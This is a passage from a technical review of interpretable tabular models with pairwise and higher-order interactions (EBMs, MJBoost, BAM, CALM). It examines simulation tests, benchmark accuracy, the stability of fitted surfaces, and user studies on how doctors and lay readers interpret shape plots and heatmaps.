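The experiment did not include EBMs or FAST, but an analyst can repeat it with any model by adding a known interaction between two features to the outcome, refitting, and seeing how strong the interaction must be before the method ranks it highly. The rank can mislead, because the added interaction is ranked against real ones and the two features may already interact in the original data.

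### When three or more features act together

A pairwise-interaction model has no term for a joint effect of three features. MJBoost, the method that Cheon and colleagues propose, does not have this limit. It is a boosting method, but each round adds a small formula instead of a tree:

h(x) = g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …)

Each feature passes through its own inner curve φ, the results are added, and the sum passes through an outer curve g. If g is a straight line, the formula is additive. If g bends, all the features in the sum interact. For example, with straight inner curves and an exponential g, one formula gives exp(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The product x₁x₂ needs the sum of two such formulas, each with a quadratic g, because x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²].

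The algorithm fits a formula to the residuals by alternating between two steps. It holds the inner curves fixed and fits g as a smooth spline, then holds g fixed, approximates it locally by straight lines and refits all the inner curves at once. Each formula depends on its features only through one sum, so averaging over the features outside a term requires only the distribution of their part of the sum. MJBoost can therefore split the finished model exactly into main effects, pair surfaces and a remainder that involves three or more features.

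To test the method, Cheon and colleagues generated eight independent features, spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, and let the outcome depend on the first k of them. They used three families of functions:

- exponential: exp(s)
- sine: sin(2s)
- product: x₁x₂…xₖ

Here s is the sum of xₚ + ½ sin(2xₚ) over the k features, divided by √k. Each run had 3,000 training and 2,000 test observations, with noise at a tenth of the function's standard deviation. The results are averages over three runs. The error in the next table is the root mean squared error divided by the function's standard deviation, so a perfect model scores 0 and always predicting the mean scores about 1.

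| Family and order k | Variance that needs three or more features | MJBoost | MJBoost without its remainder | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2 | 0% | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.048 |
| Exponential, 3 | 3% | 0.017 | 0.185 | 0.206 |
| Exponential, 6 | 10% | 0.053 | 0.327 | 0.372 |
| Sine, 3 | 88% | 0.085 | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Product, 3 | 100% | 0.138 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Product, 6 | 100% | 0.823 | 1.017 | 1.004 |

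At order three in the exponential family, the EBM's error is 0.206, twelve times that of MJBoost. Most of the gap comes from the restriction to pairs, since MJBoost does almost as badly without its remainder. An error of 0.206 means that the EBM misses only about 4% of the variance.

In this case, each pair surface shows the right pattern at its average strength. The exponential of a sum is a product of three factors, one per feature, so the third factor scales the interaction between x₁ and x₂. The heatmap doesn't show this scaling. The true interaction is about a third as strong as the surface indicates at the lowest value of x₃, and about twice as strong at the highest.

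For the product of three features, the pair surfaces should be blank. Raising x₂ makes the effect of x₁ more positive when x₃ is positive and more negative when x₃ is negative, so the interaction averages to zero over x₃. But x₁ and x₂ do interact at every value of x₃ except zero, even though their surface is blank. The EBM's error of 1.003 suggests that the model is missing something, but on real data an outcome that was mostly noise would produce a similar error.

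The sweep suits MJBoost well because the exponential and sine functions have exactly the form of one of its formulas and the features are independent. The product family is a fairer test, and MJBoost does worse on it as the order rises. At order six, it attributes 13% of its variance to pairs and 5% to main effects, although the true function has neither. More flexible models can therefore also show pair interactions that do not exist.

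When features are correlated, curves and pair surfaces can reproduce much of a three-way effect. A fourth function from Hu and colleagues includes two three-way terms, 0.5x₁x₂x₃ and 0.5x₅x₆, the second applying only when x₄ is positive. With uncorrelated features and 500,000 observations, GAMI-Tree had an error of 0.559, against 0.337 for XGBoost, which can represent three-way interactions. With a correlation of 0.5, GAMI-Tree's error fell to 0.337 and XGBoost's rose to 0.386. The correlation helps GAMI-Tree's predictions, but part of the pattern in a pair surface may then come from a third feature.

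Interaction detectors can make a similar mistake. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, retrain a model without feature j, without feature k and without both. If Δ is the resulting rise in prediction error, the score is

iLOCOⱼₖ = Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ

If the outcome depends only on the product of two features, removing one raises the error as much as removing both, so the score is positive. If the effects of two independent features add, the score is zero under squared error. In one simulation with 500 observations and ten independent features, the only interaction involved x₁, x₂ and x₃ together. Two of the five methods tested, including one version of iLOCO, still ranked (x₁, x₂) first among the 45 pairs about a quarter of the time.

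Little and colleagues suggest that splitting a small sample made their version unstable. The formula may also have contributed to the error. Under squared error, a three-way effect raises all three Δ terms by the same amount, so it counts in full towards each of its pairs. A second version of iLOCO avoided the error, but it combined many small models that each used only two of the ten features, so it could hardly have represented a three-way effect.

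### Intervals for pair terms

Little and colleagues also derive confidence intervals for their score that work with any model. In 50 simulated datasets, once the sample was large enough, the 90% intervals for a pair with no interaction contained the correct value at least about 90% of the time. The correct value is the trained models' score on new data, not a property of the function that generated the data, so an interval can be valid even when the score is misleading about that function.

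Correlation between features can make scores misleading. If two important features are nearly interchangeable, removing either barely worsens the predictions, but removing both worsens them a lot, so the score is strongly negative. Little and colleagues use this to find important correlated features, but it could also hide a real interaction between them. Their analysis of car ratings shows another problem. One of the leading interactions is between "4 doors" and "5+ doors", but no car has both, so the data contain only three of the four combinations that a double difference requires.

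Cui and colleagues tested their intervals on a function of eight features with seven interacting pairs, using 20,000 training observations. The 95% intervals covered almost all the true effects. On the original Californian data, the number of rooms and the population had the highest interaction score, 1.53, with an interval from 0.03 to 3.03. Ranking by score alone would put this pair above latitude and longitude, whose interaction was more certain, with a score of 0.90 and an interval from 0.24 to 1.56.

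The usual intervals for EBMs are too narrow even without pairs. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* tested them on purely additive functions with 1,000 observations, refitting an EBM on 250 resamples of each dataset. The 95% intervals for the model's output covered the true value only 29% of the time with five features and 51% with twenty. The paper's modified procedure reached about 95%, but with five features its intervals were nearly seven times as wide and its predictions were less accurate. The theory behind this procedure covers single-feature terms, and extending it to terms that share features requires further conditions. In a standard EBM, every surface shares its features with two main effects, so the theory doesn't guarantee the coverage of the surface's error bars.

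### Stability across samples

An analyst can also refit the model on different samples and check whether the same surfaces appear. Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, did this ten times on each of nine datasets. For each term, they divided the squared differences between the ten fits by the sum of their squared values. A score of 0 means the fits are identical, and a score of 1 means they average to zero. They compared two existing neural models with their own, which forces every row and column of a surface to average to zero during training.

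Their overall instability scores for pairwise models ranged from 0.026 to 0.053, compared with 0.038 to 0.089 for the other two. Adding pairs made their model less stable on all nine datasets. On the Californian housing data, its score rose from 0.012 to 0.035. The scores combine main effects and surfaces, so they don't show how much of the instability comes from the surfaces.

Park and colleagues also tested whether a term's size indicates that it belongs to the true function. On three synthetic functions, they measured how often a true term was larger than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. Their model scored between 0.94 and 1.00. Of the two other models, one scored about 0.5 and the other between 0.31 and 0.38. This fits the theory, because without a rule for dividing effects between terms, a large interaction surface may contain only main effects. Purifying the other models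 after training might have narrowed the gap.

Neither test measures how often rerunning the selection picks the same pairs. A related result for single features is discouraging. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 XGBoost models, each on a different 80% of the same data, and ranked the features by importance. The order of 45 pairs of features was unstable, and the least stable pair switched order about half the time. When all 50 models used the same rows and XGBoost did no random sampling, the rankings were identical whatever the random seed. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is stable, and a test of stability has to vary the data too.

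### From simulated to real data

A simulation can prove that a method misses a certain kind of interaction, as with the sine terms. Success is weaker evidence, because it may depend on the functions the researcher chose. Most of these tests score only whether a method picks the right pairs, but an analyst checking a heatmap against known facts also needs its peaks to be in the right places and its cells to have the right signs.

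Simulated tables usually contain every feature that affects the outcome, but real tables rarely do. Suppose house prices fall steeply over the first few kilometres from the coast, and the table contains coordinates but not distance to the sea. A surface for latitude and longitude could then predict well and appear in every new sample, even though neither coordinate itself affects buyers. The surface would correctly show where houses are expensive, but not that distance to the sea is the reason.

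The distinction between true and false pairs is also sharper in a simulation, where a researcher can set an interaction to exactly zero. In real data, many pairs probably interact a little on any given scale, and a good test would detect most of them with enough observations. It is then more useful to know how large an interaction is and whether it would change anyone's reading of the model, which a list of true pairs doesn't include.

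## Comparisons on real data: what pair terms add and what simpler terms cost

In 2013, Lou and colleagues found that adding pair terms to additive models cut their error by an average of 16% on five regression datasets and 19% on five classification datasets. Random forests had 17% and 21% less error than the additive models without pair terms. Boosted trees have since become the usual black-box benchmark for tabular data, and newer comparisons cover many more datasets.

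### How close pairwise models come to black boxes

Cheon and colleagues compared three models on the 35 regression tasks of OpenML-CTR23, a public benchmark. The models were an EBM with default settings, their own MJBoost, which can represent interactions of any order, and LightGBM, a popular program for boosting ordinary decision trees. They tuned LightGBM separately for each task, which gave it an advantage over the EBM.

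In the per-task results, the EBM's error was lower than LightGBM's or at most 5% higher on 16 of the 35 tasks. On the median task, it was about 7% higher. On three tasks (auction verification, video transcoding and the frame rates of video games), it was more than three times LightGBM's.

MJBoost was significantly more accurate than the EBM on 21 tasks and significantly less accurate on two. Its error was about 6% lower on the median task and 29% lower by the geometric mean, though a few tasks with very large gains account for much of the 29%. Not all of the gain comes from higher-order interactions, because MJBoost also differs in how it handles features with many categories, such as the game or the graphics card in the frame-rate data.

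The gap is smaller for classification. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across 32 two-class tasks, the average AUC was 0.895 for the EBM and 0.894 for LightGBM. But LightGBM had the lower log-loss, meaning better predicted probabilities, on 20 of the 32.

Competitive models of this kind can also be built from splines instead of trees. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a spline-based model on TALENT, a large suite of tabular datasets. The model ranked in the top third when compared with 29 baselines for regression and 32 for classification. But in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, a spline model did worse than an EBM on every measure, although both used the same four interactions. The same paper reports a better average rank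 for interactions chosen with a foundation model than for those chosen with FAST. Average rank reflects how often one method beats another, but the differences in performance may be small.

### A small share of the variance and a large share of the error

Cheon and colleagues also decomposed the fitted MJBoost models. In the median task, the main and pair effects together reproduced 99.2% of the variance of the model's predictions. Dropping the remainder, which involves three or more features, raised the test error by a median of 4.1%. But the error at least tripled on five tasks. It rose by between 252% and 1,981% on four of them, and from 1.10 to 3.41 decibels on the fifth, which was predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections.

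These results are compatible because they use different yardsticks. The 99.2% is a share of the variation in the predictions, while the rise in error is relative to what the full model still gets wrong. Suppose the remainder accounts for a share r of the outcome's variance, the full model leaves a share e unexplained, and the two are uncorrelated. Dropping the remainder then multiplies the error by

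√(1 + r/e)

With r = 0.8% and e = 20%, the error rises by 2%. With the same r and e = 0.1%, it triples.

The next table gives each error as a percentage of the error from always predicting the mean. Except for wing noise, the third column is approximate, because it applies the rise in one test fold to the average error over ten folds.

| Task | Full MJBoost | MJBoost without its remainder | EBM |
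|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game frame rates | 0.4% | 8% | 3% |
| Naval propulsion plant | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Auction verification | 4% | 20% | 16% |
| Wing noise | 16% | 49% | 22% |
| Video transcoding | 6% | 73% | 35% |

On the first two tasks, the curves and surfaces still explain more than 99% of the outcome's variance. Their error is many times the full model's only because the full model is almost perfect. The difference matters to an engineer who needs that precision, but someone who wants to know what drives the outcome would lose little. The curves and surfaces leave roughly a quarter of the variance unexplained for wing noise and roughly half for video transcoding, so those plots omit a substantial part of what the full model has learned. A median over 35 tasks doesn't reveal such cases.

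Dropping the remainder also makes the loss of accuracy from stopping at pairs look larger than it is. On four of the five tasks, the EBM had a lower error than the truncated MJBoost, although neither can represent a three-way effect. The truncated model keeps the curves and surfaces that MJBoost fitted alongside the remainder, and MJBoost's decomposition averages over combinations of features that may never occur. An EBM fits its curves and surfaces without a remainder, so they can capture part of the higher-order pattern when the features are related.

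Refitting the model with simpler terms gives a fairer estimate of how much they increase the error. Cheon and colleagues refitted MJBoost on their development datasets, first with main effects only and then with at most two features per formula. The table shows how much higher each version's error was than the full model's.

| Dataset | Main effects only | Main effects and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | +248% | +65% |
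| Energy efficiency of buildings | +215% | +32% |
| Concrete strength | +30% | +3% |
| California housing | +23% | +5% |
| Power-plant output | +12% | +3% |
| Abalone age | +3% | +2% |

Pair terms recover most of what main effects miss on every dataset except the last, where there is little to recover. Restricting the model to pairs still reduces performance substantially on the first two datasets, but by about 5% or less on the other four.

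### BAM: one hill or valley per surface

Koike's bivariate additive model (BAM) restricts every surface to a single smooth hill or valley, giving up flexibility so that people can inspect the surfaces. The model has no separate main effects. Its prediction, on the link scale, is a constant plus the height of each surface at the case's feature values.

Each one is an asymmetric version of the two-dimensional bell curve. Take a point (z₁, z₂), measure its position relative to the centre (b₁, b₂), and rotate the axes by an angle θ:

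h₁ = cos θ (z₁ − b₁) + sin θ (z₂ − b₂)

h₂ = −sin θ (z₁ − b₁) + cos θ (z₂ − b₂)

The height is then

f(z₁, z₂) = a exp(−½ (h₁²/λ₁ + h₂²/λ₂))

The surface is a hill if a is positive and a valley if a is negative. The asymmetry comes from λ₁ and λ₂, which each take one value on the positive side of the centre and another on the negative side. If a = 10 and λ₁ is 4 on the positive side and 1 on the negative side, the height two units from the centre along the first axis is 6.1 on the positive side and 1.4 on the negative side. Eight numbers describe the whole surface, whereas an EBM uses up to 4,096 cells.

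The model chooses its pairs while it trains. At first, each of the two inputs to a surface is a weighted average of all the features. The entmax function computes the weights and can set some of them to exactly zero. Over the first stage of training, a temperature setting falls from 1 to 0.001, which pushes each set of weights towards a single feature. The algorithm then fixes each input to the feature with the largest weight and refines the hills in a second stage. If both inputs settle on the same feature, the surface becomes a curve.

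The result depends on the random starting values, so Koike trains the model ten times and keeps the version with the lowest training error. Different starts could lead to different pairs. Koike leaves for future work the question of whether the components are identifiable.

The next table gives Koike's errors for a BAM with 15 components, in dollars for California and in rentals for the bicycle data.

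| Model | California housing | Bike Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 72,800 | 141.9 |
| EBM without pairs | 55,000 | 99.8 |
| BAM | 58,900 | 66.0 |
| EBM with pairs | 46,200 | 49.4 |
| XGBoost | 46,900 | 40.6 |

On the bicycle data, BAM achieves about two thirds of the improvement that an EBM gets from adding pair terms. On the California data, it does worse than an EBM with no pair terms. A likely reason is that a single hill can't represent a state with several expensive areas, and the 15 components also have to cover every other influence on prices.

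With five pairs per feature, the pairwise EBM in this comparison has 36 curves and surfaces for California and 78 for the bicycle data, while BAM has only 15 plots. But several of BAM's 15 hills may involve the same feature, and readers must then add them up, as they would with an EBM.

Koike also reports results on three classification datasets, where BAM's AUC is within 0.02 of the pairwise EBM's. Logistic regression's AUC is within 0.015 of BAM's on all three, so these datasets hardly test whether a model can represent interactions.

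Simple surfaces are easier to compare with expert knowledge, but their smoothness is not evidence that they are right. BAM would fit one smooth hill even if the data had two peaks or a sharp edge. The formula also allows the hill's highest point to lie outside the data, where there are no observations.

### CALM: several curves per feature

The bicycle model with separate hour curves for working days and days off is a conditionally additive local model, or CALM, from *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*. It has no surfaces. Each feature has one or more curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which curve applies:

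g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ^(rᵢ)(xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the number of the curve that applies to feature i, given the values of the other features. The fitting algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a black-box reference model, by default XGBoost.
2. For each feature, trace how the reference model's prediction for each record changes as that feature moves over its range. If these traces differ a lot between records, grow a small tree of conditions that separates records with different traces.
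3. Keep only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the reference model.
4. Fit one curve for each remaining condition by boosting, using the actual outcomes.

The traces for hour have commuting peaks on working days but not on days off, so a split on working day greatly reduces their spread. By default, a split must reduce the spread by at least 5%, and a tree must explain at least one more percentage point of the reference model's variance. The third step also removes duplicates, since an interaction between hour and working day makes the traces of both features differ, but the model needs to split only one of them.

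By default, a tree may have two levels, so a feature can have up to four curves. This lets a CALM represent some interactions of three features, such as a separate curve for the hour on working days in the second year. But a CALM switches abruptly from one curve to another when a condition is met. If the effect of humidity changed gradually with temperature, a CALM would have to approximate the change with a few of these switches.

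The paper reports results for 14 regression and 10 classification datasets. A selection of the regression errors follows.

| Dataset | EBM without pairs | CALM | EBM with pairs | XGBoost | Curves CALM adds | EBM surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 | 5.4 | 10 |
| California housing | 55,000 | 52,000 | 47,000 | 45,000 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Wing noise | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 | 4.4 | 5 |
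| Power-plant output | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 0 | 4 |
| Parkinson's motor score | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 15.4 | 18 |

CALM did better than an EBM without pairs on 11 of the 24 datasets and drew on the other 13. The paper counts a difference only if it exceeds the standard deviation across five test folds. This spread is large on small datasets, so a draw there is weak evidence that CALM was no worse. On the appendicitis data, which has only 106 patients, CALM's accuracy was 0.841 and the EBM's was 0.868, which counts as a draw.

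CALM did worse than the pairwise EBM on eight of the 14 regression datasets, matched it on five and did better on one. On the classification datasets, it did worse on three and matched the EBM on seven. CALM can miss an interaction. On the power-plant data, no tree passed its thresholds, so it remained a plain additive model, while adding four pairwise surfaces lowered the EBM's error by 7%.

A plain additive model has one curve per feature. Beyond these, CALM added an average of 8.2 curves in regression and 7.9 in classification, while the EBMs added 14.3 and 15.2 surfaces. CALM added more than the EBM on some datasets, such as one on the energy use of household appliances, where it added about 35 curves and the EBM added 26 surfaces. These EBMs used only 0.9 pairs per feature. At the current default of five per feature, they would have many more surfaces and perhaps a larger lead in accuracy.

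The extra lead may be small, however. On the California data, eight surfaces reduced the EBM's error from about 55,000 to 47,000 dollars. Koike's EBM included all 28 possible pairs and had an error of 46,200 dollars. The two papers used different test folds, but the last 20 surfaces seem to have improved accuracy very little for the additional reading they require.

Deeper trees make CALM more accurate but harder to read. On the bicycle data, its error is 73.7 with one level of conditions, 62.4 with two, 56.7 with three and 48.7 with six. The plot for hour has two curves with one level, four with two and eight with three. According to the paper, a reader can no longer answer questions from the plot at a glance once there are three levels.

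### Why an accurate model can still have a wrong surface

A large drop in held-out error from adding pairs shows that a sum of the fitted curves was not enough. In Koike's comparison, pairs halve the error on the bicycle data, so features there almost certainly interact on the scale of rentals. But the improvement comes from all of the surfaces together, so it gives little information about whether any particular part of one plot is right.

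Accuracy is averaged over the data, so a large mistake in an area with few rows barely changes it. Each row of the Californian data describes a small district. Suppose a surface is wrong by 100,000 dollars in an area that contains one district in a thousand, and that this mistake is unrelated to the model's other errors. It raises the overall error from 46,200 to about 46,308 dollars. The standard deviation across Koike's test folds was 1,200 dollars, so the increase would be too small to notice. If the area contains no districts, the mistake doesn't affect the measured error.

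*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) describes a similar problem for main effects. A model that favours few features can leave out a rare one, such as an uncommon disease, and remain accurate overall while predicting poorly for patients who have the disease. Pairwise surfaces are more prone to this problem than single-feature curves because their data are sparser.

Random test sets are also a problem for data about places. They contain districts close to those in the training set, so they test how well the model fills in gaps between neighbours rather than how well it predicts for a region it has never seen. Dimitriadis and colleagues added splits to TALENT in which the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. They report that the additive structure of their model was an advantage over LightGBM on these splits. That makes additive models more attractive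 when conditions change, but the result is still an average over the test points and does not verify individual surfaces.

Models with the same accuracy can also have different plots. Some of the differences arise because one function can be divided among its terms in different ways, and purification with agreed weights removes these. The rest remain after purification because the models are different functions and make different predictions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) explains that models with almost equal performance may rely on different features and patterns, which researchers call the Rashomon effect.

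Two such models can differ very little in accuracy. Suppose the outcome is 0.3x₁x₂ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. All features have mean 0 and variance 1, x₁ is independent of the others, and x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.95. A model with the true surface for x₁ and x₂ has a root-mean-square error of 1, while a model that instead uses the best multiple of x₁x₃ has an error of 1.004. The two models would show different interactions, but it would take a very large test set to tell which is better.

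*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* compares three additive models of the COMPAS data on reoffending. Their accuracy is similar, but their curves give very different impressions of the data. The curves of the most accurate model suggested that there was no racial bias, but its small advantage in accuracy is a poor reason to believe its curves over the others. In the CALM experiments, five interpretable models, some with interactions and some without, had accuracies between 0.678 and 0.686 on COMPAS, and the standard deviation across folds was above 0.01. Accuracy therefore can't show whether a COMPAS model needs interactions, let alone which surfaces are right.

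The plots vary more in some cases than in others. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) approximates the set of additive models whose loss is close to the lowest achievable. For the MIMIC-II hospital data, with a tolerance of 1%, the paper draws 100 versions of each curve. Many follow the same general trend, but some differ visibly. A feature that appears in all 100 versions deserves more trust than one that appears in only a few.

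A simpler check of the same kind is to refit the model on different samples. The CALM paper did this for the 376 features in its 24 datasets. All five cross-validation models agreed on whether to split the feature in 77% of cases, and on the full set of conditioning features in 71%. Both figures include features that all five models left unsplit. The algorithm considers splitting only about half of the features in a dataset, so many of these agreements are easy to reach.

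An analyst can also examine held-out errors region by region instead of averaging them over the whole test set. If predictions in a region are consistently too high or too low, some term that covers it is probably at fault. Each region needs enough data for this check. With a typical error of 46,200 dollars, the average over 85 districts has a standard error of about 5,000 dollars, so a consistent error of 10,000 dollars would be just large enough to detect. A 20% test set for California has 4,128 districts, about one per cell of a 64 × 64 grid, so the check works for broad areas but not individual cells.

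*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that when many models predict about equally well, experts can often choose one that is also simple, fair or consistent with what they know, without losing accuracy. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but if experts choose one because its map of house prices looks right, the map's agreement with the known expensive areas is no longer an independent test of the method.

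## Experiments with readers: can people read the plots?

Experts can choose between accurate models, or reject a bad surface, only if they can read the plots. Reading involves several skills, and an experiment on one may reveal little about the others. The simplest is finding a term's value, such as its value for 8 am on a day off. Working out how the prediction changes if the hour moves from 8 to 10 am is harder. To check a model against known facts, readers must also notice when a surface is wrong, for example because it shows a commuter rush on Sundays.

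### Twelve doctors and eight plots

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) trained a pairwise model on the MIMIC-III intensive care records to predict death in hospital. They showed twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany four of the model's curves and four of its heatmaps. Two of each contradicted medical knowledge. The doctors watched a ten-minute training video, then filled in a paper questionnaire about each plot while viewing an interactive version on a screen.

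The first two questions on each plot tested whether the doctors could read values from it. They had to find the risk score for given inputs, then find inputs that gave a certain score. They got 91% of the 192 answers right, and most errors came from rounding or from reading the neighbouring cell. This was an easy test, because the doctors could read values by moving the mouse over the plot and rarely had to judge a number from its colour. The questions also avoided cells too small to see. Hegselmann and colleagues call value reading a very weak indicator of interpretability.

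The doctors then judged 30 yes-or-no statements, three to five per plot. Some concerned the direction of a change, such as whether risk falls as a patient's motor response improves when oxygen saturation is steady. The doctors were right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so if they guessed whenever they were unsure, they knew about two thirds of the answers. Curves and heatmaps gave similar results. The doctors' median rating of their own understanding was "certain", although about one answer in six was wrong.

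The most common complaints were that the heatmaps showed only weak signals and that the risk fluctuated with small changes in the inputs. Four comments mentioned how long it took to find a particular risk score in a heatmap. The design of the plots caused some of these problems. All the plots shared one colour range, which made the interactions look faint, and the software allowed 256 bins per feature, four times the current EBM default for surfaces.

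### Lay readers

People without training seem to find heatmaps much harder. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, with no technical knowledge of machine learning. The interviews covered four imagined decisions: selling a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and studying for an exam on birds. A researcher went through cards showing twelve kinds of explanation with each participant and answered questions about them. Participants then picked and ranked the cards they would find useful.

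One card showed a heatmap of two features, and Jin and colleagues report that only a few participants could interpret it correctly. They give no count, the interviews had no scored questions, and the plots used made-up content instead of a real model's output. The finding is therefore an impression from interviews, though participants had difficulty even though they could ask for help. The heatmap was meant to show the combined effect of both features on the outcome, which should be easier to understand than an interaction surface without its main effects.

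The participants liked single-feature curves and readily used them to think about changes, such as how much a little more exercise would lower the risk of diabetes. One participant noted that a curve for house size has limits, because a small new house can sell for more than a large old one. Jin and colleagues count this as a complaint that curves ignore interactions, but separate curves for size and age could account for that price difference.

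The doctors' better results are consistent with this, because the doctors had a training video, specialist knowledge of the features and statements to accept or reject. The lay participants had to work out for themselves what the heatmap meant.

### Predicting the effect of a change

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests its own model, CALM, which draws several curves per feature instead of surfaces. In an online study, 25 volunteers answered multiple-choice questions about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals. They answered one set of questions using CALM's curves and the other using a pairwise model's main effect and heatmaps. They got 54% right with the curves and 34% with the heatmaps, a statistically significant difference.

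The appendix reports separate results for two questions, and their averages match these totals. The following table shows the percentages converted into numbers of correct answers.

| | CALM's curves | Main effect and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| How long the hour takes to lower the prediction by 50 rentals | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| The other question | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 17 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
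| Both questions, the other 12 participants | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The total difference is ten correct answers, and seven of them come from one question. On that question, three right answers out of 25 is no better than guessing unless there were more than eight options, and most participants got it wrong even with CALM's curves.

The paper stresses that the curves' advantage holds among self-rated advanced or expert participants, who got 65.4% right with the curves and 30.8% with the heatmaps. Nearly all of the advantage comes from this group, since the other participants did about equally badly with both displays. Expertise did not help with the heatmaps, which suggests that familiarity with this kind of plot is not enough for this task.

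The design favoured CALM in some ways. Participants first practised on five questions about a synthetic CALM, answering 83.2% correctly, but had no practice with the pairwise model. The instructions described in the appendix explain only CALM's plots. Participants always saw CALM first, so they may have read the heatmaps better because of practice or worse because they were tired. The paper acknowledges that the study did not balance the order or the datasets.

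The study also changed the model and the display together. People using the pairwise model had to combine several plots in their heads, which a computer could have done for them. The study therefore gives some evidence against making readers add up heatmaps, but little against pairwise models themselves. It also doesn't contradict the doctors' 83%, since the doctors judged one plot at a time and chose between only two options.

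A small study of another tool also suggests that curves are easier to understand than separated interactions. *FINCH* (2025) describes a program that plots a black-box model's average prediction against one feature, first for all records and then for records that resemble a chosen case in other features. Five machine-learning experts tried it on data about bicycle rentals and diabetes. They all quickly understood the curves for one feature and, with some help, could interpret the curves for added features. All five struggled with a view that separated the main effects from the interaction, and only three eventually felt they understood it. The study recorded comments and ratings but no accuracy scores. The experts still rated the tool's usability highly, at 82 out of 100, so a high overall rating doesn't show that users find every part easy.

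All five experts also kept changing feature values to see what happened to the prediction. If readers can do this, they don't need to work out the effect of a change from the plots.

### Jagged curves and mental effort

Koike objects that EBMs' surfaces are too jagged to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested a related idea on curves. They recruited 83 people online and excluded the 26 who made a mistake on any of five questions about line graphs. The remaining 57 ranked, compared and rated 144 curves from three kinds of additive model, with all labels and context removed. The ratings measured mental effort from 1 to 9, and at least twelve people rated each curve.

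The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning local maxima and minima:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

This formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. It predicts a rating of 3.9 for a curve with four kinks and 7.1 for one with fifty. Each additional kink adds less to the predicted rating. The second adds about 0.56 and the twelfth about 0.11. When people chose the more demanding of two curves, the formula gave the higher rating to the curve they chose 75% of the time and to the other curve 16% of the time. In the remaining cases, both curves had the same number of kinks.

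Perceived effort is not the same as misunderstanding, though Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more participants misread values on the curves that the formula rated as harder. But they excluded nearly a third of the recruits, so the results apply to people who are already good at reading line graphs.

The formula can't be carried over to surfaces. The surface for a product of two centred features rises towards two opposite corners and falls towards the other two. It has no peak or hollow in its interior, so the formula would give it the lowest possible effort, 1.7, although readers must see that the effect of one feature reverses depending on the value of the other. In a 64 × 64 heatmap with independent noise in every cell, about two cells in five would be higher or lower than all four of their neighbours. That makes some 1,600 kinks and a predicted effort of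 11.9, on a scale that ends at 9. Readers of a heatmap also have to judge colour instead of height, and the experiment did not involve colour.

Busier surfaces probably also take more effort to read, as the doctors' complaints about fluctuating risks suggest. An analyst who draws a surface as several curves could count the kinks on each, but the study did not measure the effort of comparing curves, because participants rated each one separately and without context.

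### Reading more into a plot than it shows

A person can read a plot correctly and still draw a conclusion that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One of the plots showed how a single applicant's score would change if one feature changed. Participants generally understood what the plots showed, but when they needed information that a plot did not contain, they often made up an answer without realizing it. For example, some judged how important a feature was by the look of its curve.

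Giving readers more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that explains why the current plot can't be used to answer a question, then offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, it significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions. How well people recognize what an explanation leaves unspecified may also depend on the model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an experiment with 200 participants, people were more often right about this when the explanation described a logistic regression than when it described a decision tree.

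Interaction surfaces carry this risk because they leave out the main effects. A doctor who wants to know which patients are in most danger may wrongly assume they are in the darkest cell. None of these experiments measured how often readers make that mistake, and the doctors' questionnaire encouraged it. One of its statements about the heatmap for heart rate and temperature was that a heart rate above 120 goes with a higher risk of death. The heatmap shows only the interaction, so a doctor could read its colours correctly and still be wrong about the model's predicted risk.

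### Noticing that a surface is wrong

This skill matters most for checking a model against known facts, and the evidence on it is the weakest. The closest test is another question from the doctors' study. Hegselmann and colleagues asked the twelve doctors whether they would include each of the eight plots in a model for predicting deaths. The doctors' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If all twelve had rejected exactly the four plots that contradicted medical knowledge, alpha would have been 1.

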